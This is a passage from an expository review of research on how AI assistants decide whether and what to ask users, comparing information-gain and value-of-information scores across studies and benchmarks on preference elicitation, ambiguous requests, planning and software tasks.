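However, choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than direct prompting, although the same shortcut had almost doubled the success rate in Twenty Questions. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a question about the user's favourite ice cream. Like the earlier question about thrash metal, it has an unpredictable but irrelevant answer, as questions about taste often do. The two versions differed only in whether they scored questions by entropy or by the full EIG, so the gain came from the score.

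The experiment can't show whether real people would prefer the films. The model that answered the questions also rated the films, judging them against a single paragraph. How well a model simulates a user can also depend on the subject. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 with an invented persona imitated people well on articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions.

There were also only a few hypotheses, each a brief description of a film fan, so the EIG measured how well a question distinguished between them rather than how much of the user's taste was still unknown.

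### Tests with real users

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained a model on many people's choices between responses to find a few basic patterns of taste, and described each new user as a mixture of these patterns. Their system repeatedly asks the user to choose between two responses whose comparison it is especially unsure about. It can estimate the user's mixture after 10 to 20 choices. In a test with human volunteers, the personalised responses won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default responses.

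The default responses used no information about the user, so this result shows that personalisation helps, but not that the questions were well chosen. Much of the gain may come from the patterns in how people's tastes tend to vary. Given these patterns, the system has only a few numbers left to find for each user, and even random comparisons might reveal them fairly quickly. A fair test of the questions would keep the patterns and the number of comparisons the same, but choose the comparisons at random for half of the users.

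In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) chose comparisons by a rule closer to value of information. Their system writes a pool of responses, such as 20 answers to "What should I cook for dinner tonight?", and keeps track of every set of feature weights that fits the user's choices so far. It then asks the user to compare the response that currently looks best with the rival that could beat it by the most under any of those weights. It stops when no rival could be much better, so it doesn't ask about tastes that wouldn't change the choice of dinner.

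Pădurean and colleagues report that the system needed few comparisons with both simulated and real users. It needs so few because it treats every choice as free of error, so one mistaken choice can exclude the user's true preferences. OPEN allows for errors in the user's choices, which means asking more questions.

### Choosing the right features

An information score measures uncertainty only about the features the system has listed. If article length isn't among GPT-4's ten features, no question about length will score well, however much the reader cares about it.

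*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in a test on investment advice. A language model played five kinds of investor, each with hidden preferences, and each system had 15 turns to find the best of 75 portfolios for that investor. Regret was how much worse the recommended portfolio was for the investor than the best one. After one turn, average regret was 0.28 for the researchers' system, also called GUIDE, and 0.68 for OPEN. By the fifth turn, GUIDE's had fallen to 0.04, over 90% lower than OPEN's.

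Both systems choose questions by EIG, so the score can't explain the difference. To find out what did, Tiwari and colleagues built GUIDE up from a basic version that could only ask for comparisons between portfolios. They first added prior beliefs drawn from a survey of investors, then the ability to discover new features during the conversation, and finally other types of question. This table gives the share of the initial regret that each version removed per turn, up to its best turn:

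| Simulated investor | Comparisons only | + survey priors | + new features | + other question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, young | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.237 | 0.316 |
| Balanced, mid-career | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.246 |
| Conservative, retired | 0.096 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.112 |
| Focused on sustainability | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.244 | 0.248 |
| Focused on global spread | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.281 | 0.128 |

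The rate for the investor who cared about sustainability rose more than twentyfold between the first version and the third, although both versions chose questions by EIG. Nearly all of the rise came with the discovery of new features.

Adding question types other than comparisons helped some investors and hurt one. It also made the later turns less stable. For two investors, the full system quickly reached a good recommendation and then drifted away from it, while the version limited to comparisons improved more steadily and ended with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a late question of a rarely used type can have a high EIG and yet disturb a belief that already fits the user well. They had already adjusted the raw EIG because it tends to favour question types whose predicted gains are large but seldom occur.

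The test favours GUIDE in one respect. The investors' hidden preferences were weighted sums of portfolio features, which is also how GUIDE represents preferences, while OPEN had to rely on features that a language model made up. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini also competed strongly when prompted to ask their own questions without any score. They were slower than GUIDE to reach their lowest regret for two investors but close to GUIDE for the other three.

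Whoever designs the score must also decide what the information should be about. Learning that someone loves silent comedies doesn't help a film service that has none to offer. GUIDE therefore measures uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios rather than about the weights. *VISTA* (2026) describes a similar approach for surveys, which scores each question by how much its answer should reveal about the person's answers to a set of target questions. This comes closer to value of information, but it still doesn't account for what is at stake.

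In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025), questions chosen by EIG steadily improved predictions of the answers to a separate set of target questions on three datasets. Asking more questions chosen for how much they differed from each other in meaning did not always help.

### Preferences that people have not formed yet

All these scores assume that the user already has a preference for the question to uncover. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form their preferences on the spot, influenced by the options in front of them. *DimSteer* (2026) builds on this idea and gives the example of a writer who doesn't know in advance that they want a message to be warmer or less deferential, but recognises the preference once someone points out the choice.

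In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested how often this happens. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. All of them needed examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. However, the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so some of these may have been guesses that the person would have changed later.

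A score that assumes the user knows the answer will overrate such questions. Suppose a hiker is buying boots and has never heard of lug depth (tread depth). If half of all hikers need deep lugs and half need shallow ones, the score for "Deep or shallow lugs?" is 1 bit. But this hiker will say "I don't know" either way, so the question yields no information. If the assistant first explains what lugs do, and the hiker then has a 75% chance of being able to answer correctly, the question is worth 0.75 bits. As with the questions about shellfish and egg, the two steps are useful only together. The explanation alone yields no information about the hiker, so an assistant that looks only one step ahead would never give it.

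Tests with simulated users who know everything about themselves miss this problem, and they reward an assistant for asking as many questions as it can. Saracay and colleagues observed that GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions. They built a shopping benchmark, CoShop, whose simulated users can state some preferences only after the assistant shows them examples or explains something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 28% of the time after five turns of conversation. In conversation, none of the five models tested got above 56% in any of the three product categories.

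These figures depend on how much the simulated users don't know. For a typical film in CoShop, the user can answer a plain question about only 9 of the 88 relevant features, which seems low. And although CoShop's users become aware of their preferences gradually, a target item fixes those preferences from the start. If a real person's preferences form during the conversation, information gain has a more basic problem, because it compares two beliefs about the same unknown and the question changes that unknown. A leading question might persuade a hesitant shopper to want wool, and an assistant that didn't allow for its own influence would count the shopper's agreement as information.

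To look for this kind of influence, Li and colleagues compared the judgements of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a description. Similar proportions of the two groups said "yes" to each test case. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Asking the same people again some days later would better test whether the questions had uncovered a lasting preference.

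People also develop preferences about the questions themselves. In a study described in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), reactions to being asked seemed to vary more between people than between tasks, and participants began to form views on how they wanted the system to ask. One user may therefore welcome a question that annoys another, even if it would reveal as much about both.

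## When is a question worth the cost of asking?

A question that annoys the user may still be worth asking if the answer prevents a bad mistake. To weigh the value of information (VoI) against the annoyance, someone has to estimate how good each result would be and how much the question would bother the user.

### Ranking questions by their likely answers

Rao and Daumé made an early attempt to estimate the benefit, for questions that people might ask about a post on a technical forum. They called their score the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), a name for VoI when the answer is certain to be true:

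EVPI(question) = sum over possible answers of P(answer) × utility of the post with that answer added

The formula doesn't subtract the utility of the post as it stands, but this doesn't change the ranking because that utility is the same for every question about the post.

Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 exchanges from three StackExchange forums. Each exchange consists of a post, a question in the comments, and the author's answer, which may be a reply or an edit to the post. For any post, their system finds the ten most similar posts in the collection, including the post itself, and uses the questions and answers from those posts as candidates. One neural network estimates how likely each answer is for each question, and another estimates the utility.

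"Utility" here meant how complete the post would become. Rao and Daumé had no direct measure of completeness, so they trained the network to give a 1 to the question and answer that actually followed a post and a 0 to nine pairs from similar posts. The score therefore measures how closely an answer resembles what forum users asked for and got, whether or not anyone solved the problem. Many of the 0 labels were also wrong, since about 60% of the posts that experts checked had more than two questions that both experts found acceptable, not counting the original.

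The evidence for the method was modest. In 27.7% of the 500 test posts, its top-ranked question was one an expert had picked as the best, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that didn't average over possible answers and 17.5% for random choice. When Rao and Daumé removed the original question from the candidates, the neural models no longer differed significantly from one another. The method also doesn't account for the cost of asking, so it can rank questions but can't recommend asking none.

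### Putting a price on each question

Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed cost from the VoI of each question, and their assistant acts once no question is worth its cost. They tested this rule on four tasks:

- guessing one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices
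- buying a product online after the researchers had deleted details such as size and colour from the request

The value-of-information (VoI) rule was compared with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. For the fixed-number and threshold methods, the reported results are the best from several settings. VoI matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1, for example, it predicted flights as well after an average of 1.5 questions as the fixed-number method did after four.

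The paper's largest lead, 1.36 points, comes from the animal and medical tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each score covers ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20:

| Cost per question | VoI | Best alternative | What the best alternative does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asks until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asks until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asks five questions |
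| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asks until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asks nothing |

The 1.36-point lead occurs in the middle of this cost range, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a high-cost result. At the two highest costs, VoI did worse than the best alternative. The size of the lead is also uncertain, because it is given as 0.26 points in another table in the paper for the same model, tasks and cost.

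The score of −0.96 means that the assistant either overestimated what its questions were worth or was unlucky. With accurate estimates, an assistant that asked only when a question's value exceeded its cost would do at least as well on average as one that asked nothing. Choosing the highest of several rough estimates makes overestimation more likely, because the highest is often the one with the largest upward error. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

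In two games with a cost of 0.05, the rule responded to the stakes. In the animal game, the VoI assistant stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, while the assistant with a 90% confidence threshold needed 17 to reach the same guess. In the medical game, the threshold assistant stopped after nine questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the VoI assistant asked 13 and got it right. Dong and colleagues chose these games as illustrations, so the games don't show how often the rule helps.

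People seem to behave similarly. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments that people tend to ask in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss. Its model uses expected regret, the loss someone can expect from acting now rather than with full information. This equals the VoI of a question that would resolve all uncertainty.

### Taking the hypotheses from the tools

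An assistant can rely less on a model's stated beliefs if its task limits what the user could mean. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to assistants that operate software tools. If a user says "call Alex from work" and only one of the two Alexes in the contact list has a work number, asking "Which Alex?" would be pointless. If the user wants to text Maya, who has two equally likely numbers, asking which one to use would raise the assistant's chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 100%, so the question's value is 0.5.

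This value is a probability gain, so texting the wrong number counts as much as deleting the wrong file. The penalty for asking applies only when the assistant returns to a detail it has already asked about, so the first question about each detail carries no penalty, however trivial the detail.

Even with this simple score, Suri and colleagues report 7–39% better coverage of ambiguous tasks than other methods, while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. A language model simulated the user in these tests.

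### Asking, acting and being corrected

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extend the method to requests in ordinary language and to users who can correct a wrong answer. Their system, REVOIR, works as follows when it answers an ambiguous question:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve a user with each meaning. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
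3. The model drafts five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates a reply from a user with each meaning, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and rates that. The average rating, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking.
4. The system asks the best question if that has a higher value than answering now. Otherwise it answers.

One test question is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user means the original, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and asking which film they mean costs 0.1. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" has an expected value of 0.7. Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the system should ask.

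Now suppose the user can reply "No, I meant the remake", also at a cost of 0.1. Answering at once is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, which is better than asking. The correction costs the user as much as the question would, but most users won't need to make one. (This assumes that the wrong answer does no harm before the user corrects it, which is reasonable for film trivia.)

REVOIR sets the chance of a correction to 100% minus the probability of the most likely meaning, and uses that figure for every answer it considers. It doesn't simulate whether each user would object. This is crude because an answer that covers both films would need no correction, even if the system were unsure which one the user meant.

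An answer that covers both meanings also leaves little to gain from a clarifying question. "Gwenn in 1947, Attenborough in 1994" serves either user, so its value is close to 1 without asking anything. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often gave long answers that covered several meanings, and when it reasoned first and then answered directly, it did better than all the methods that could ask questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that their grading didn't penalise length, but for a request like this one, the longer answer may be the best response. VoI depends on the best available action, so an assistant that doesn't consider covering several meanings will ask too many questions.

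### Value of information against information gain

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built REIGN, a version of REVOIR that maximises expected information gain (EIG). It uses the same beliefs, candidate questions and simulated replies, but its reward measures how concentrated the belief is instead of how good the answer would be. Another version, entropy thresholding, keeps asking until the belief is concentrated enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, both came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

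The paper gives more detail for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. These are the results with the highest word limits, which make long exchanges cheap for REVOIR and REIGN. Correctness runs from 0 to 1:

| Method | Questions (no corrections allowed) | Correctness | Questions + corrections (corrections allowed) | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR (VoI) | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |
| REIGN (EIG) | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.556 |
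| Entropy thresholding | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Prompting, with a written thought before each step | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |

Answering directly without asking questions scored 0.495, and a model that saw the right answer and rephrased it scored 0.619. The differences between the methods are therefore small compared with how much any of them could improve.

The main advantage of VoI was that the assistant stopped asking sooner. When the two systems asked roughly the same number of questions (two, four or five), REVOIR's answers scored only about 0.01 higher than REIGN's. When users could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions as before, while the number REIGN asked hardly changed. An EIG score gives the assistant no reason to stop while another question could still reduce its uncertainty.

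How long REIGN continues also depends on how its reward is scaled. The reward runs from 0 for complete uncertainty to 1 for certainty, and the system subtracts a penalty for the words used. If the reward ran from 0 to 0.1 instead, REIGN would stop much earlier. There is no natural way to convert bits into a user's time, which is a good reason to prefer VoI when the assistant has to decide whether to ask at all.

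In this test, prompting matched REVOIR when users could make corrections, but it took more questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, however, prompted models asked very few questions and gave worse answers than REVOIR. Longer reasoning reduced the number of questions further without consistently improving the answers. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to work on the answer rather than to consider whether the user had been clear.

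Language models supplied both the reward and the simulated users in these tests. REVOIR chooses questions using a model's ratings of draft answers, and a second model grades the final answers by similar criteria, which gives REVOIR some advantage over REIGN. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people from their university to check the grades. They found the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons and agreed with the grader in 41 of the other 57.

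They also checked whether the simulated user accepted the same answers as a person would. People agreed with 64 of the 71 acceptances but only 8 of the 18 rejections. Some of the disagreement arose because people overlooked a conflict with the intended meaning. Real users may therefore accept some wrong answers, and a system that relies on their corrections would not detect those mistakes.

Another difference between simulated and real users is that real users sometimes give unhelpful replies. The researchers made the simulated user give one, such as "Just go with your best guess", 20% of the time, without telling the system to expect this. REVOIR still gave the most correct answers when corrections weren't possible.

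### Making breakfast

The second test of REVOIR involved longer plans. It used the simulated home from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), where an assistant prepares breakfasts for 16 invented people. Each person has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. Programs check whether the breakfast satisfies each preference that applies, so no model has to judge the result.

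Patel and colleagues also trained a model to ask questions. During training, a teacher model that knew the preferences chose each action. The student model learned either to copy that action or to ask a question that would have made it more likely to choose that action.

REVOIR, which needs no training, satisfied 59% of preferences for people whose preferences also appeared as examples in its prompt, and 56% for new people. The trained model satisfied 44% and 43%. REVOIR asked about two questions per task and the trained model nearly ten. These are the results for new people, with Llama-3.1-70B as the assistant:

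| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompting, with a written thought before each step | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained model | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole sets of preferences, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, whole sets of preferences, with examples | 50.2% | 2.4 |
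| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

All four versions of REVOIR use VoI, yet the weakest did no better than prompting. It treated each hypothesis as a complete set of preferences and had no examples of what people tend to like. Giving each preference its own probability raised the result by 16.5 percentage points, and adding the examples had a similar effect. Much of REVOIR's success therefore came from a better belief about the user. The test didn't include a version that used EIG, so it's hard to know how much came from VoI.

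It is also puzzling that REVOIR stopped after two questions, even though an assistant given all the preferences did 9.5 points better than REVOIR's best version. The researchers set the penalty for each question at 0.0005, where satisfying every preference is worth 1, so even 20 questions would subtract only 0.01. REVOIR may have stopped because it looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are valuable only in combination, as in the shellfish and egg example. Overconfident beliefs would also make it stop early.

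### When in a task to ask

In the breakfast test, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. An assistant on a longer task can also start working and ask later. It might find the missing fact in a file and not need to ask the user. But if it takes 30 steps to build a report by calendar quarter and then learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, it has wasted most of that work.

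Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what waiting costs. They took 84 tasks with something missing from the instructions and supplied the missing fact at a set point in the work. The models couldn't ask for it themselves. Each set of instructions lacked a particular kind of information, such as the goal (what to produce) or the input (which data to use). This table gives the share of cases in which a model succeeded at least once in three tries, depending on how far into the task it received the fact:

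| Task and missing fact | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Using tools, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Repairing code, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Repairing code, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

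In the tool tasks, learning the goal was very valuable 10% of the way through the task but had little value by the 30% mark. These tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% mark is the first or second step. Information about the input was less valuable at first, but its value declined more slowly.

In the code repairs, supplying the missing goal even at the 90% mark raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that any clarification after the halfway point leaves the model worse off than none. Late information may still have helped because a model can usually rewrite code. The groups are also small. In the first row, the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 was from 14 successes to 9, out of 18.

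Gulati and colleagues also let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions seem late, but the sessions can't show how much the delay hurt performance, because the models failed most of the tasks even with full instructions, and supplying the goal early hardly helped.

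The VoI rules of Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare asking now with acting now. For a long task, the rules would also need to include the value of doing some work first and asking later. That value depends on what the assistant might discover by itself and how much of the work it could undo.

### Who sets the rewards and costs

Dong and colleagues call their method "parameter-free" because it has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to choose the rewards and the cost per question, which determine when the assistant stops asking. Suppose a question would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by 0.1 percentage points. If a correct diagnosis is worth 10, the question is worth 0.01, well below a cost of 0.05. If a correct diagnosis is worth 1,000, the same question is worth 1, or 20 times its cost. Making a diagnosis worth ten times as much as an animal guess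 is convenient for an experiment, but most patients would value a diagnosis more highly than that.

The cost assigned to a question is also a choice. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering test, a message has no cost up to a word limit, and then the cost rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. Under this formula, ten short questions cost no more than one, although many users would find ten far more annoying. Neither formula includes the loss of privacy when an assistant asks about someone's symptoms.

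Comparing methods over a range of penalties for asking avoids relying on a single value. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting a fixed penalty from the correctness score for each question or correction. With the best settings for each method, REVOIR ranked first whenever the penalty was above 0.008, or above 0.002 if users could correct the answer. At a penalty of 0.008, a user would accept 12 questions to raise the score by 0.1. Most people would probably lose patience sooner, which favours REVOIR, but none of these experiments measured how much of a burden a question is to a real user.

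## Can a benchmark measure what a question was worth to the final result?

An assistant that chooses questions by value of information has to estimate what each answer would change before the user replies. A benchmark designer can measure the change without grading the question's wording, by taking a complete task, hiding a fact from the assistant, and comparing the results with and without that fact.

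### Hiding one fact

*Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025) measures a question's worth to the final result using HotpotQA, a collection of trivia questions that each require several facts from Wikipedia. One trivia question is when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. An assistant model is told that the composer was Terry Riley, but isn't given the sentence with his date of birth. It writes a question, and an answering model replies with the best match from a list of about 40 sentences, including the hidden one. A third model then answers the trivia question. The assistant's score is the improvement in that answer, measured by its overlap with the correct words.

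On 400 test questions, hiding a fact lowered the average score of the final answers from 71.7 to 53.0. Questions written by one of the researchers raised it to 68.8, recovering 84.4% of the loss. GPT-4o's questions recovered 46.2%. But a program that just repeated the trivia question recovered 29.6%, probably because the answering model favoured sentences that shared words with the question.

Finding the hidden fact did not always improve the final answer. A small model that Toles and colleagues trained obtained the hidden sentence more often than GPT-4o did (189 times against 145) but improved the final answer less often (72 times against 80). Only about 28% of the final answers could improve at all. In the other cases, the third model might already know the fact, or fail even with it. The same question can also be worth less to a model that knows more. Hiding a fact lowered GPT-4o's score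 by 9.2 points when it gave the final answers, and lowered the score of one of the smaller, older models by 22.0.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses logic, planning and school mathematics problems with facts removed, so that each can be solved with one more fact. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the assistant needs to know how many she started with to work out how many are left. The assistant picks a question from a list, and a program has already worked out which choices are right. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on over 90% of the mathematics problems, but on only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems.

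These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer tests are less restrictive. *MIRA-Math* (2026), for instance, makes the model write its own request instead of picking one from a list. QuestBench also scores a question only on whether it makes the problem solvable, regardless of the size of the mistake it would prevent.

### The cost of not knowing a fact

Ask2Decide, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, measures the size of the mistake. It has 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. A person or model called the operator sends the assistant a request and incomplete records, and has a few facts that the records lack. The assistant can ask questions and run a solver before it submits a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the assistant may revise it up to twice.

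A plan that breaks a rule has a loss of 1. Otherwise its loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to a maximum of 1. To value a hidden fact, the scorer considers two versions of the task, one in which the fact holds and one in which the records are right. It finds each plan's loss in both versions and keeps the larger. The fact's regret is the smallest of these numbers:

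regret = minimum over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if the records are right)

This is the loss that even the safest plan might incur if the assistant doesn't ask. Decision theorists call it minimax regret.

Unlike VoI, minimax regret requires no probabilities, which is convenient for a benchmark because nobody has to estimate how often a van breaks down. The drawback is that a rare problem gets the same weight as a common one. In the earlier meal example, leaving out the nuts can lose at most 3, while including them can lose 20, so the regret of not knowing is 3 however rare the problem is. The VoI is 1.5 if half of users can't eat nuts and only 0.02 if one in a thousand can't. Both measures are zero for the same facts, those that don't change which plan is best.

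Regret also distinguishes facts that change the best decision from facts that only lower the profit. In a task about blending sweets, the best possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if the recorded price of glucose syrup were still correct, and $5,110 if the recorded price of maltose were. The syrup price has a regret of zero once the other facts are known, because the best blend is the same at either price. The company earns less than it would at the recorded price, but no question could have prevented that. The maltose price changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093.

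Of the 235 hidden facts, 131 change the best plan once the others are known. Another 95 are "twins", Tang and colleagues' term for the look-alikes that leave the best plan unchanged. These twins are the main difference between Ask2Decide and similar tests. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) also hides facts from planning requests, but it scores the assistant on whether it recovers them, not on the plan it then makes.

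### When other facts change a fact's worth

In the earlier task about door-to-door rides, the aim is the shortest total distance. These are three of its hidden facts:

| Hidden fact | Regret if the assistant knows only the records | Regret if it knows all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
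| Vehicle 2 must return by 10:40 (a twin) | 0 | 0 |

Each of these facts only rules out plans, so its regret is the percentage it adds to the shortest distance. If the shortest plan that fits the records covers 100 km, the shortest one that also brings vehicle 1 back by 10:00 covers 135.3 km, so a question about that deadline looks very valuable at the start. But once the assistant knows everything else, the deadline adds only 0.7%, because one remaining plan that meets it is almost as short as the best.

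The limit on ride times, by contrast, changes nothing on its own, because at least one of the shortest plans that fit the records already keeps every ride under 25 minutes. The limit adds 14.1% after the other facts have ruled out those plans.

Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) extends these terms to information, defining its value by the decision it is used to make. Here the deadline behaves like a substitute for the other facts, and the limit like a complement to them.

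Giving each question a single fixed value would be misleading. Tang and colleagues compute the regret for an assistant that knows none of the other hidden facts and for one that knows all of them, but an assistant in the middle of a conversation knows some of them. With five hidden facts, there are 16 combinations of the other four that it might already know, and each could give a different regret.

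The Shapley value, from game theory, reduces these combinations to one number per fact by averaging the value the fact adds over every order in which someone could learn the facts. In the earlier example, knowing only that the user can eat shellfish, or only that they can eat egg, was worth 0, but knowing both was worth 1, so each fact has a Shapley value of 0.5.

*Asking What Matters* applies this idea to software repairs, where automated tests show whether a repair works. Removing information from 700 bug reports lowered a coding assistant's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages had the highest estimated importance (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.098), although the margins of error overlap. *Asking What Matters* argues that the information most often missing is not the most valuable, but its figures conflict. In its table, error messages are missing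 most often, from 65% of reports, while its text gives that figure for the expected behaviour.

Developers can use such averages to work out what assistants should usually ask about, but the averages don't measure what a particular question was worth, because that depends on the bug and on what the assistant had already learned.

### What four models asked about

Tang and colleagues tested four models on all 43 tasks. They also gave each model every hidden fact at the start, to see how well it could plan with nothing missing:

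| Model | Questions | Plan-changing facts learned | Twins learned | Loss, initial plan | Loss, all facts given | Loss, final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The models could usually solve the problem when they had all the facts, but they rarely found out enough by asking. Between 58% and 98% of their initial plans broke a rule, compared with 5% to 28% when they had the facts from the start.

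Three of the models learned 39% to 52% of the plan-changing facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, while GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. This slight preference for plan-changing facts is uncertain, because each model attempted each task only once and each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The preference disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the plan-changing facts and 39% of the twins.

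However, even a perfect asker would ask about some twins, because a twin's regret usually depends on its actual value, which the assistant doesn't know before asking. A 10:40 deadline for vehicle 2 changes nothing, but a 9:30 deadline might have changed the whole plan, so the question could have had a positive VoI. This is the difference between expected and realised gain described earlier. The labels record which answers turned out to matter, and a fair target for the models would be the percentage of twins that a well-informed planner would ask about.

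The plan's loss is also too coarse to measure individual questions well. If five hidden facts each rule out the assistant's plan, an assistant that discovers four has the same loss of 1 as one that discovers none. The benchmark therefore needs the regret of each fact as well as the loss of the plan.

Scoring the final plan would hide most of the differences in how models ask questions. After a rejection, the assistant knows that something is wrong and can repair the plan by trial and error. GLM-5.3 Flash asked less than one question per task, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 between the initial and final plans. The other three models ended with almost equal losses despite starting with quite different ones. Tang and colleagues therefore base their main score on the initial plan.

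### Scoring a whole conversation

RegretBench, a benchmark by Ta and colleagues, scores how the assistant handles the entire conversation, including when it stops asking questions. One of its requests is for the main actors in the film *Red Dust*. Several films share that title, so the year can show which one the user means.

The assistant may ask whatever it likes. Software matches its question to the closest variable, which Ta and colleagues call a semantic action, and a simulated user replies with the value for the intended film. If the question matches no variable, the software marks it as unsupported. The whole conversation then receives a reward:

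reward = 1 if the assistant picks the right intent, or 0 if not − token cost − penalties

The token cost is a fixed weight times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the assistant produces. Penalties apply to unsupported questions, to questions asked after the intent is clear, and to conversations that reach the limit of five questions without an answer. An assistant can also receive a penalty when the user's reply is vague or off topic, which may not be the assistant's fault.

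These are the results for four of the models on questions like the one about *Red Dust*:

| Model | Right intent | Questions | Token cost | Penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 |

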